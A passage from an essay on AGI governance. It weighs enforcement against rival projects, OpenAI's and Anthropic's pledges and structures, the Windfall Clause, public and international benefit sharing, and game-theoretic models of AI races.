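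- **Quantity.** A rival with a weaker model and ten times as many chips might do more research in total.

A factor of 3.2 also doesn't show which abilities are dangerous. If the leader had just learned to design a new weapon, a rival six months behind might be harmless until it could do the same.

### An enforcer strong enough to prevent a race

The premise that nobody would be left to stop a new race is the weakest of the three. After the project closed, governments could still inspect data centres, control chip exports and impose sanctions, much as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without any country having a monopoly. The premise is true only if a government abolishes the project without first setting up a way to detect successors.

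But whatever stopped new projects might itself become very powerful. It would need to know where the world's AI chips were, enter buildings in many countries and act before a secret project succeeded. If it also needed superintelligence to find hidden projects or defend against them, dissolving the original project would leave its most dangerous technology in use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours an internationally enforced halt and rates the halt's risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. But it rates the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium under a halt, the same as under today's lightly regulated competition, and high under a US national project.

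An enforcer needs to be stronger than the largest cheater, but it doesn't need to be stronger than everyone combined. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody could secretly gather more than 1 percent of the world's AI chips. An enforcer with 5 percent could outmatch any cheater. The governments supervising it would hold the other 95 percent and could overrule it, as long as their AI was not far worse than the enforcer's.

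This balance would not last if the body stopped improving its AI while cheaters kept finding better methods. If their methods tripled in efficiency each year, a cheater's 1 percent would be worth more than the body's 5 percent after about 18 months. To stay ahead, the body would have to resume research, which would make it an AGI project again. It could avoid this only by using chip and electricity use to catch cheaters before it had to defeat their AI. The case for a weak enforcer therefore depends on the same detection tests a government would use to decide when the danger was over.

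### A project limited to base training

Instead of dissolving the project, a legislature could limit it by law to training the base model, testing that model for catastrophic risks and building the AI researchers it needed for those two jobs. Base training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. More than five private companies would then adapt the model for particular uses, check that those uses were safe and sell access to the public.

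Allowing only the project to increase the computing power used to train base models would prevent domestic companies from racing to train ever larger ones. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices, spend the profits on lobbying or use its AI to influence opinion. Competition among the companies would give customers a choice.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, complicates this division because it usually comes after base training and has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Companies that did it themselves would still be racing, but if the project did it for them, they would have little left to compete on. To adapt the model, companies would also need either its weights, which would give thieves more targets, or access to the project's computers, which the project could cut off.

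More seriously, the project would still have the most capable AI first, and could use it for the research that might cause an intelligence explosion. A ban on lobbying would achieve little if the project's leaders secretly trained a better model and kept it for themselves. Outsiders would have to monitor how the project used its AI researchers as well as what it sold. Foreign rivals would also race as before.

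### Narrow monitoring under several states

A monitoring body would be less dangerous if it had no advanced AI and no single government controlled it. Its inspectors could track chips and large training runs and report what they found, while member states decided on punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the following year the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency had no army to abuse, but it also could not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

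Scher and colleagues give enforcement more weight. They limit their council to the United States and China so that it can change the rules quickly, though other powerful states could join later. Each country could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. These checks make it harder for the monitoring body to deceive its members, but do little for the rest of the world if the two largest powers agree to keep everyone else out.

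A monitoring body could also hire the project's former researchers, as the Moscow centre did with weapons scientists. They would be good at recognising suspicious training runs, and hiring them would keep them from working for rivals. The body should offer these jobs before the project closes, since the best researchers would have other offers within days.

Rewards could reduce the need for force. The international project that MacAskill describes for Forethought would benefit countries outside it, to give them less reason to steal model weights or cut corners on safety to compete. If a project deleted everything when it dissolved, it would leave no such benefits to offer. But a body that kept an older, safer model running could offer medical research or cheap services to countries that accepted inspections.

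### Mutual deterrence

The threat of sabotage by rival states could also prevent a new monopoly, without any central enforcer. To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build AI data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives reasons to doubt that this would stay stable. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to follow its progress and sabotage it. States can probably monitor and sabotage projects today, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips in large buildings. If better methods made training much cheaper, rivals might not find a dangerous project in time. The agenda also rates the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

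Deterrence also does little against terrorists, who have no data centres worth threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine it with measures to track chips, protect weights from theft and make models refuse dangerous requests. All three would be far less useful if the project had published its models before it closed. Rival states able to bomb a data centre where someone was training a successor still could not destroy a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

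## Company pledges to step aside, cap returns and give away windfall profits

If a private company became the single AGI project before any government had set terms for it, outsiders might have little to rely on except the company's own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about what they would do if they succeeded. Neither has a monopoly, but both have become much more powerful in the past few years, so their conduct provides some early evidence of whether companies keep such promises as they gain power.

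### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Its leaders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

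Companies very rarely promise to help a competitor win, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed. Two companies could make this promise and keep racing because each sincerely believed the other was too careless to deserve help. OpenAI also made the promise to the world in general, so no person or company could easily sue over it.

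The promise applied only if OpenAI was losing. The Charter's commitment for the case where OpenAI won is vaguer: to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid unduly concentrating power. The Charter sets no date or procedure for giving up control.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include the promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. Altman comes closest to that promise when he says he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. That could mean a pause, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger one, and OpenAI could go back to competing afterwards.

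Altman also acknowledges that OpenAI has become far more powerful in recent years, and promises to be open about any change to its principles and the reasons for it. Outsiders would learn if OpenAI dropped a promise, but they would have no way to stop it from doing so.

OpenAI did not formally withdraw the old promise. In June 2026 the Charter was still on its website, but OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work. A rival that came close to AGI would therefore not know whether to expect OpenAI's help.

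OpenAI had decent reasons to rethink the promise. In 2018 it was easier to imagine one careful project pulling ahead. If several companies are only months apart, helping one of them leaves the others racing, and two leading companies that agreed to stop competing might break antitrust law. OpenAI could have dealt with these problems by asking its rivals to make the same promise and letting a neutral panel decide when it applied, but the new principles don't include anything like this.

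### The rise and fall of the profit cap

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they could not raise enough money as a nonprofit, so they created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped what its investors could earn. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) report in *The Windfall Clause* that the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said this would let it raise the money for powerful AI and still keep its philanthropic mission.

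The cap began to loosen well before it could have affected anyone. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years.

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company whose investors could own shares without a limit on profits. That December, OpenAI argued that investors supplying so much capital wanted conventional shares. In May 2025 Altman wrote to employees that the profit cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

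OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Gioino says the Foundation gave up 74 percent of its control, but that figure is the share of the company that others own.

The Foundation may do better without the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have let all investors together receive $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything:

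| Total value to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

(The Foundation may also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row.)

The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become the single AGI project, an outcome Altman said had become less likely. But if enormous profits were so unlikely, keeping the cap should have cost investors very little. They may have disliked its complexity or thought that returns above the cap were a real possibility.

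A company that depends on outsiders is usually easier to hold to its promises. OpenAI depended heavily on its investors, but they wanted it to drop its cap on returns. The public stood to gain from the cap, but it supplied nothing OpenAI needed and had much less leverage. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could and did demand changes to the restructuring, but OpenAI still removed the cap.

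### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's structure limits what investors can demand. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits:

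- **The trust's share.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board.
- **The founders' share.** A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors.

Public shareholders therefore have at most 49.9 percent of the votes, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes attached to their share are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

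Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million, and that a separate Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million, or about 5 percent of the company, so Anthropic must have roughly 17 billion shares. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected in October, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion, and the seven pledges would total about $120 billion.

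This would be one of the largest gifts in history, but it would transfer no control. A founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have the same say over the founders' 50.1 percent. The Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. If Anthropic became the single AGI project, charities might receive a fortune while the same people continued to decide what the AI did.

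The pledges may not be binding. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires make a nonbinding commitment to donate more than half their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, which legally commits entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed something like the Founders Pledge, they could change their minds without breaking a contract.

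The founders' control is newer than the trust's. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier board, on which the trust chose four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders two and investors with preferred shares one. The founders' new share so mainly reduces the power of other shareholders. This should make Anthropic better able to resist the kind of pressure that ended OpenAI's profit cap, but it also removes one group of outsiders who might have forced the founders to keep a promise.

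If the founders opposed a handover, any handover would most likely come from the trust, which could elect directors who favored one. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's governing agreement was not public when loops wrote in early October, so outsiders could not check how hard the trust would be to dissolve.

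Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election at a time. Staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust will still choose most of the directors. Anthropic says the arrangements are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

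None of these pledges has been seriously tested. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public only in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust has not yet ordered anything that would require the founders to give up control of a decisive technology.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

The Windfall Clause is a more precise promise to share money. Before it became extremely profitable, a company would sign a contract with a separate body, the distributor. The company would agree to donate part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial share of the world's economic output, and the distributor would spend the money for the benefit of people everywhere.

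O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before income taxes and use 1 percent of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall. In their example schedule, as with tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profits inside its band. The last column is based on world output of about $120 trillion a year, close to its present level.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band donated | Band in dollars |
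|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| 10–100% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

A company with a pre-tax profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5 percent of world output, would donate nothing from the first $120 billion. It would owe 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total would be $370.8 billion, about 12 percent of its profit.

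The thresholds move with the world economy, so ordinary growth and inflation don't push companies into higher bands. The small payments in the second band are meant to give the distributor time to practice spending money well. They would also make it harder for a company that had been paying for years to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company in the second band, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world output. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, would now be in the band too. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's net income for the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, which is an annual rate of $261 billion, or about 0.22 percent of world output. The clause would use profit before tax, which is higher. If tax took a sixth of Nvidia's profit, the pre-tax figure would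 be about $313 billion a year, or 0.26 percent.

If Nvidia had signed, it would owe 1 percent of its pre-tax profit above $120 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year. Its profit would have to grow almost fourfold to reach $1.2 trillion, where the 20 percent rate begins. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the past year alone, even though it has strong competitors and no AGI, so the thresholds are no longer absurdly high for a company with a monopoly on AGI.

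### Why signing early is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign a pledge to give away windfall profits because it would please their employees, customers and governments, and because a company that shares its gains is a less attractive target for nationalization. They cite a precedent from the atomic bomb project. Union Minière, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

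The expected cost of signing would be modest. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company has a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year and value the promise at about $650 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

This low cost also underlies the argument that directors could legally sign such a pledge. Delaware courts expect corporate donations to be reasonable, but they judge business decisions by what directors knew at the time. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax but were worth far less when granted.

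But the cost rises sharply as success approaches. Suppose that by 2055 the same company thinks it has an even chance of making those profits in five years. By the same method, its promise would then cost about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. The company would not sign then, and if it had already signed, it would have a strong reason to try to get out of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the first problem and call the project time-sensitive.

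### How a company could avoid paying

The simplest way for a company to avoid its pledge is to refuse to pay. Under the earlier inequality, a company keeps its promise only if the expected punishment is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. The gain here is the avoided payment, say $370.8 billion. English courts usually set damages at what the other side lost, so the punishment would be about the same amount plus legal costs. If those costs were $1 billion, the company would expect to gain by refusing unless the chance of being made to pay was above 99.7 percent.

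The distributor could not fix this by writing an enormous penalty into the contract, because English courts will not enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. It would also struggle to claim damages for a breach before the windfall arrived. Judges ignore losses they consider speculative, and a forecast that the company will earn 1 percent of world output might seem speculative until shortly before it came true. The distributor might ask the court to order the company to keep its promise, but English courts won't do that if the distributor gave nothing in return.

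Better drafting would help somewhat. The distributor could give the company something of value in return, and the contract could let independent experts assess damages, though the company would try to appoint experts who doubted that AGI was near. The company could also promise shares instead of cash, since a court is more likely to order it to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. Other countries' laws may differ, but these difficulties are serious enough that goodwill and political pressure would probably matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

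A company could also try to keep its profits below the thresholds. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the crudest ways of doing this. The contract could cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving profits between them would not help. Paying everything out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company must account for its debts before it pays dividends.

They also consider a company that sells its AI to a buyer who has not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so they argue that the company should accept no less than the AI's full value, and the distributor would lose nothing. The argument holds if everyone can tell what the AI is worth. But if the company sold it early for $100 billion, it would owe nothing under the example schedule. Its shareholders could still profit later if they also owned part of the buyer, and a court might be unwilling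 to undo a sale to a good-faith buyer.

A company racing to build superintelligence might delay windfall payments without any trick, because it can spend nearly all its income on chips and report hardly any profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Such a company could become extraordinarily powerful before it owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which is harder to disguise, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made none.

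High taxes could make a company bound by the clause lose money by earning more. The clause counts profits before tax, and US law limits a company's deduction for donations to 10 percent of its taxable income. In the top band, a company would donate 50 cents of each extra dollar. If a government also taxed profits at 60 percent, the company would owe about 54 cents in tax even after the deduction, bringing the total to more than a dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting a fair, broadly shared tax replace the donation, with an independent body to judge whether the tax qualifies.

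### Investors, executives and courts

Signing a pledge to give away part of its windfall profits might make it harder for a company to raise money. If two companies are competing to build AGI and only one has signed, investors may prefer the other, making the more public-spirited company less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this concern as valid and suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares. The company could still offer new investors shares with a prior claim on its profits, though the distributor might then receive much less. The objection is hard to dismiss because OpenAI's investors would not supply the money it wanted until it agreed to remove a similar limit on their returns.

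The clause might make executives race harder. A chief executive usually owns only a small part of the company, so most of the profits go to other shareholders. If the clause sent hundreds of billions of dollars to causes that the executive chose, winning would bring the executive far more influence than it would without the clause. In some models, developers race less when the losers share in the winner's gains, but an executive who hates a rival's politics would take little comfort in letting that rival decide how to spend the money.

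An independent distributor with a legal duty to serve the public would reduce this danger, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend. However, they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. Having every company name the same recipients in advance would be safer. The pledges by Anthropic's founders raise the same concern on a smaller scale, because choosing who receives $120 billion would itself be a form of power.

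A company rich enough to owe a large payment might also be too powerful to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it could defeat any legal challenge, use its AI to find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor part of the company. These measures could work against a very rich company that still depended on banks, customers and the police, but they would do little against one with a decisive strategic advantage.

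Their most useful suggestion for that case is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. The distributor could then use the AI to search for hidden profits and prepare its own case. But the company could cut off that access as easily as it could stop paying, unless the distributor already had its own copy of the model and the chips to run it.

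## Sharing the gains with the public and with other countries

Under the pledges AI companies have made so far, the companies decide how much to share and with whom. A government could instead take a share of the gains by law, or a group of countries could set each country's share in a treaty. A successful AGI project would probably accept either arrangement more readily than a handover, because it could pay people without giving them control over the project.

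### What a project could share, and why

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide the possibilities into financial proceeds, access to finished AI systems, and the resources for building new ones. Proceeds can be cash or shares in a company, and resources include computing power and know-how. These differ in how easily the project could take them back:

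| What the project shares | What recipients can do with it | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Buy anything | It can stop future payments |
| Shares | Collect profits, and perhaps vote | Only by seizing or diluting them |
| Access to a model | Use it on the project's terms | Yes, within minutes |
| Computing power | Run or train their own models | Easily if the chips are in the project's country |
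| Know-how | Build AI themselves | No |

Know-how is the hardest benefit to take back and the most dangerous to give, since recipients could use it to build weapons or join an AI race. Shares are also fairly hard to take back, and they don't give anyone a dangerous ability, which helps explain why so many proposals rely on them.

Access alone may do little for the poorest people. Dennis and colleagues point out that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

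One motive for sharing is fairness. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, however, let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. One of the paper's five arguments is that human rights can entitle people to technology they need for a decent life, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this claim weakens once basic needs are met. Other arguments rest on the luck of where someone is born and on the worldwide store of knowledge that every inventor draws on. They treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing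 the technology, so a project could fully satisfy it without giving up any control.

Another motive is stability. AI that replaces workers would move income to its owners, and poorer countries could lose the advantage they now have in labour-intensive industries. Payments could reduce the resulting hardship and unrest.

A leading country might also offer other countries money or access in exchange for following safety rules or giving up their own risky projects, as the United States offered reactors in exchange for restraint under Atoms for Peace. This motive conflicts with fairness, which would send most of the money to the poorest people. Such deals are mainly worth making with countries that could build dangerous AI, and few of those are poor.

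### American proposals for a public stake

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By early July it was discussing giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and it hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are government-sponsored investment accounts for children.

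Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The government would also get equal representation on each company's board, according to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, a Chinese news article that cites Bloomberg.

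| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 5% | 50% |
| Votes and board seats | None reported | Voting shares and equal board representation |
| Beneficiaries | American households | Americans, through dividends and spending on housing, health and education |
| Status | "Very preliminary" talks in early July 2026; probably needs an act of Congress | Published in June 2026; unlikely to pass a Republican Congress |

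McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund in Sanders's bill would be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would take $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies do not yet make a profit.

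OpenAI's offer would bring people very little money. A 5 percent stake in a company would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic in October. If a fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, each American would get about $11. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration.

A government that owns shares also has a reason not to restrain the company. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Suppose releasing a model would raise a company's value by $200 billion and do $60 billion of harm to the public. A government with a 5 percent stake would gain $10 billion, less than the harm, so it should still block the release, but one with a 50 percent stake would gain $100 billion and might allow it.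 Allowing the release could be the right decision if the estimate of harm were accurate. But the share price would rise at once, while the harm might come years later or fall on other countries, so officials would be tempted to underestimate the harm. Taxes on profits already give the government a weaker form of this incentive.

Sanders intends the fund's board to use the public's votes to stop decisions that would, for example, destroy many jobs. But the president would choose the board's members, and they would vote half the shares in every large American AI company. The fund would therefore make it much easier for a president to combine those companies into a single project.

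The dividend could also turn voters against a handover. If a national AGI project paid Americans $350 billion a year and an international body then shared the same sum among 8.2 billion people, each American's annual payment would fall from $1,000 to about $43.

### The reserve in "Intelsat for AGI"

Neither American proposal gives foreigners anything. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan for Forethought would reserve 10 percent of a multinational project's equity for countries "in good standing". It would divide half of the reserve equally among them and the other half by population. If 190 states qualified, a state with 3 percent of their population would receive

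5% ÷ 190 + 5% × 0.03 = 0.026% + 0.15% ≈ 0.18%

The table shows what three countries would get if the project distributed a yearly profit of $3 trillion:

| Share of population | Share of equity | Yearly income | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (about India's) | 0.93% | $27.8 billion | $19 |
| 3% (about Nigeria's) | 0.18% | $5.3 billion | $22 |
| 0.01% (about Guyana's) | 0.027% | $0.8 billion | $980 |

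The half of the reserve that is split equally among countries gives very small countries far more per person, which might win their support in a negotiation but does little to reduce poverty. The United States, with its 52 percent, would receive about $4,500 per American, though it would have paid for its shares.

To be in good standing, a country must have kept to the project's limit on training runs and must not have attacked a member. Besides receiving equity, it would be able to buy access to models and trade in products made with AI. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a "fair share", a term the draft does not define, of newly valuable resources. A country that lost its good standing would lose all this and any other trade related to AI.

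The reserve would give countries almost no say in how the project is run. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get a seat on the board. Even if the reserved shares counted as investment, a country would need over 19 percent of the population to pass 1 percent through the reserve alone, and no country has that many. A country that wanted a seat would have to buy more shares as a member.

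### Selling shares to the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests that AGI could come from private companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. He presents this as an improved version of the current system and says governments could adopt it without first negotiating a new international organisation. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

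Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. World share ownership is also very unequal, but its score is slightly lower, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

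Worldwide share ownership can spread profits widely but easily leave control with a few people. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But when Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

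Sanders's tax is the kind of measure Bostrom wants governments to rule out. If companies paid it in new shares, a foreign pension fund's 1 percent stake in a company would shrink to half a percent, and the other half would go to the American public. A country that wants foreigners to trust their shares in its AI companies would have to take the public's portion before foreigners buy in, or use ordinary taxes.

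Bostrom admits that rivals such as China would probably keep their own AI projects, because the host government could still refuse to export the best AI. He expects foreign ownership to reduce their urgency only slightly, unless the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

### Whether sharing slows a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two identical rivals who are both able to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D what a catastrophe would cost each rival. The follower receives a share S of the value:

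- Leader's expected gain: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's expected gain: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a rival prefers to lead or follow. Each prefers to lead if V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where the rivals rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

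Suppose, with invented numbers in trillions of dollars, that I is 1, D is 20 and π is 0.8:

| Follower's share (S) | Rivals rush to deploy if V is above | Leader expects a gain if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 50% | Never | 12.5 |

Doubling D would raise the figures in the last column but not those in the middle one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. An equal split eliminates the region, because the follower gets as much as the leader without paying I, though in this example 45 percent is enough. Sharing a tenth makes little difference, and under MacAskill's reserve even China would get less than 1 percent, unless it bought more. An equal split might also make each rival wait for the other to deploy even after AGI had become safe, unless they shared the cost as well.

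Whether sharing prevents a race depends largely on the two rivals having the same view of the danger. Suppose they split the value equally and V is 10, but each thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 70 percent. Each then expects to lose 1 by leading and 2.5 by following, so both race anyway. Tan recognises that such beliefs speed up a race, but works out their effect only for the case without sharing.

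Tan would also require developers to post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Without any sharing, the collateral needed to close the region would be 2D, or $40 trillion in this example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, and so recommends combining a smaller amount with shared gains.

An earlier model supports a similar conclusion about sharing, but the money goes to different recipients. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assumes that safety work slows a developer down, so each developer chooses how much speed to give up for safety. For a developer, a rival's victory is e times as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/e, up to 1. For example, a leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8 has a 25 percent chance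 of avoiding disaster.

Donations under the Windfall Clause make losing less painful and so reduce e. If developers consider those donations a fifth as bad as a disaster and all pledge half the prize, e falls to about 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 percent. If they all pledge 80 percent, the leader can choose complete safety. A government that would never give a rival 45 percent of the gains might agree to spend that share on world health.

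In the same model, sharing technology can have the opposite effect. If the follower used the leader's know-how to halve the gap, Δ would fall to 0.1 and the chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 12.5 percent. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing AI technology could draw a country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A project that wants to reduce racing should therefore offer money or finished services before know-how.

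Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain from joining the clause if it takes effect only when everyone joins, especially if the race is very dangerous. They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But these findings apply to developers that are still racing. A developer that had already won would gain by keeping the money unless it valued the donations as highly as its own profits.

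Both models assume that the winner keeps its promise to share the gains. If Tan's follower is promised 45 percent but thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of receiving that share, the promise is worth about 11 percent, and most of the suicide region returns.

### When the project can cut people off

Sharing the gains without sharing control leaves recipients dependent on the project's goodwill. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might build its economy and public services around another country's AI, and the supplier could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed its policies. Losing the AI then could leave the country worse off than if it had never accepted it. A leading state could also restrict trade in AI that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restrictions as a benefit.

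In 1963 the United States agreed to supply nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress required countries that bought American fuel to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. India refused, and American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s. France took over as supplier in 1982, but a country that depended on the world's only superintelligence would have no other supplier to turn to.

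Even citizens can lose a payment they have come to expect, but they can respond by voting, which foreign recipients of an AGI project's money could not do. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. At the next election for governor, in 2018, Alaskans chose a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount.

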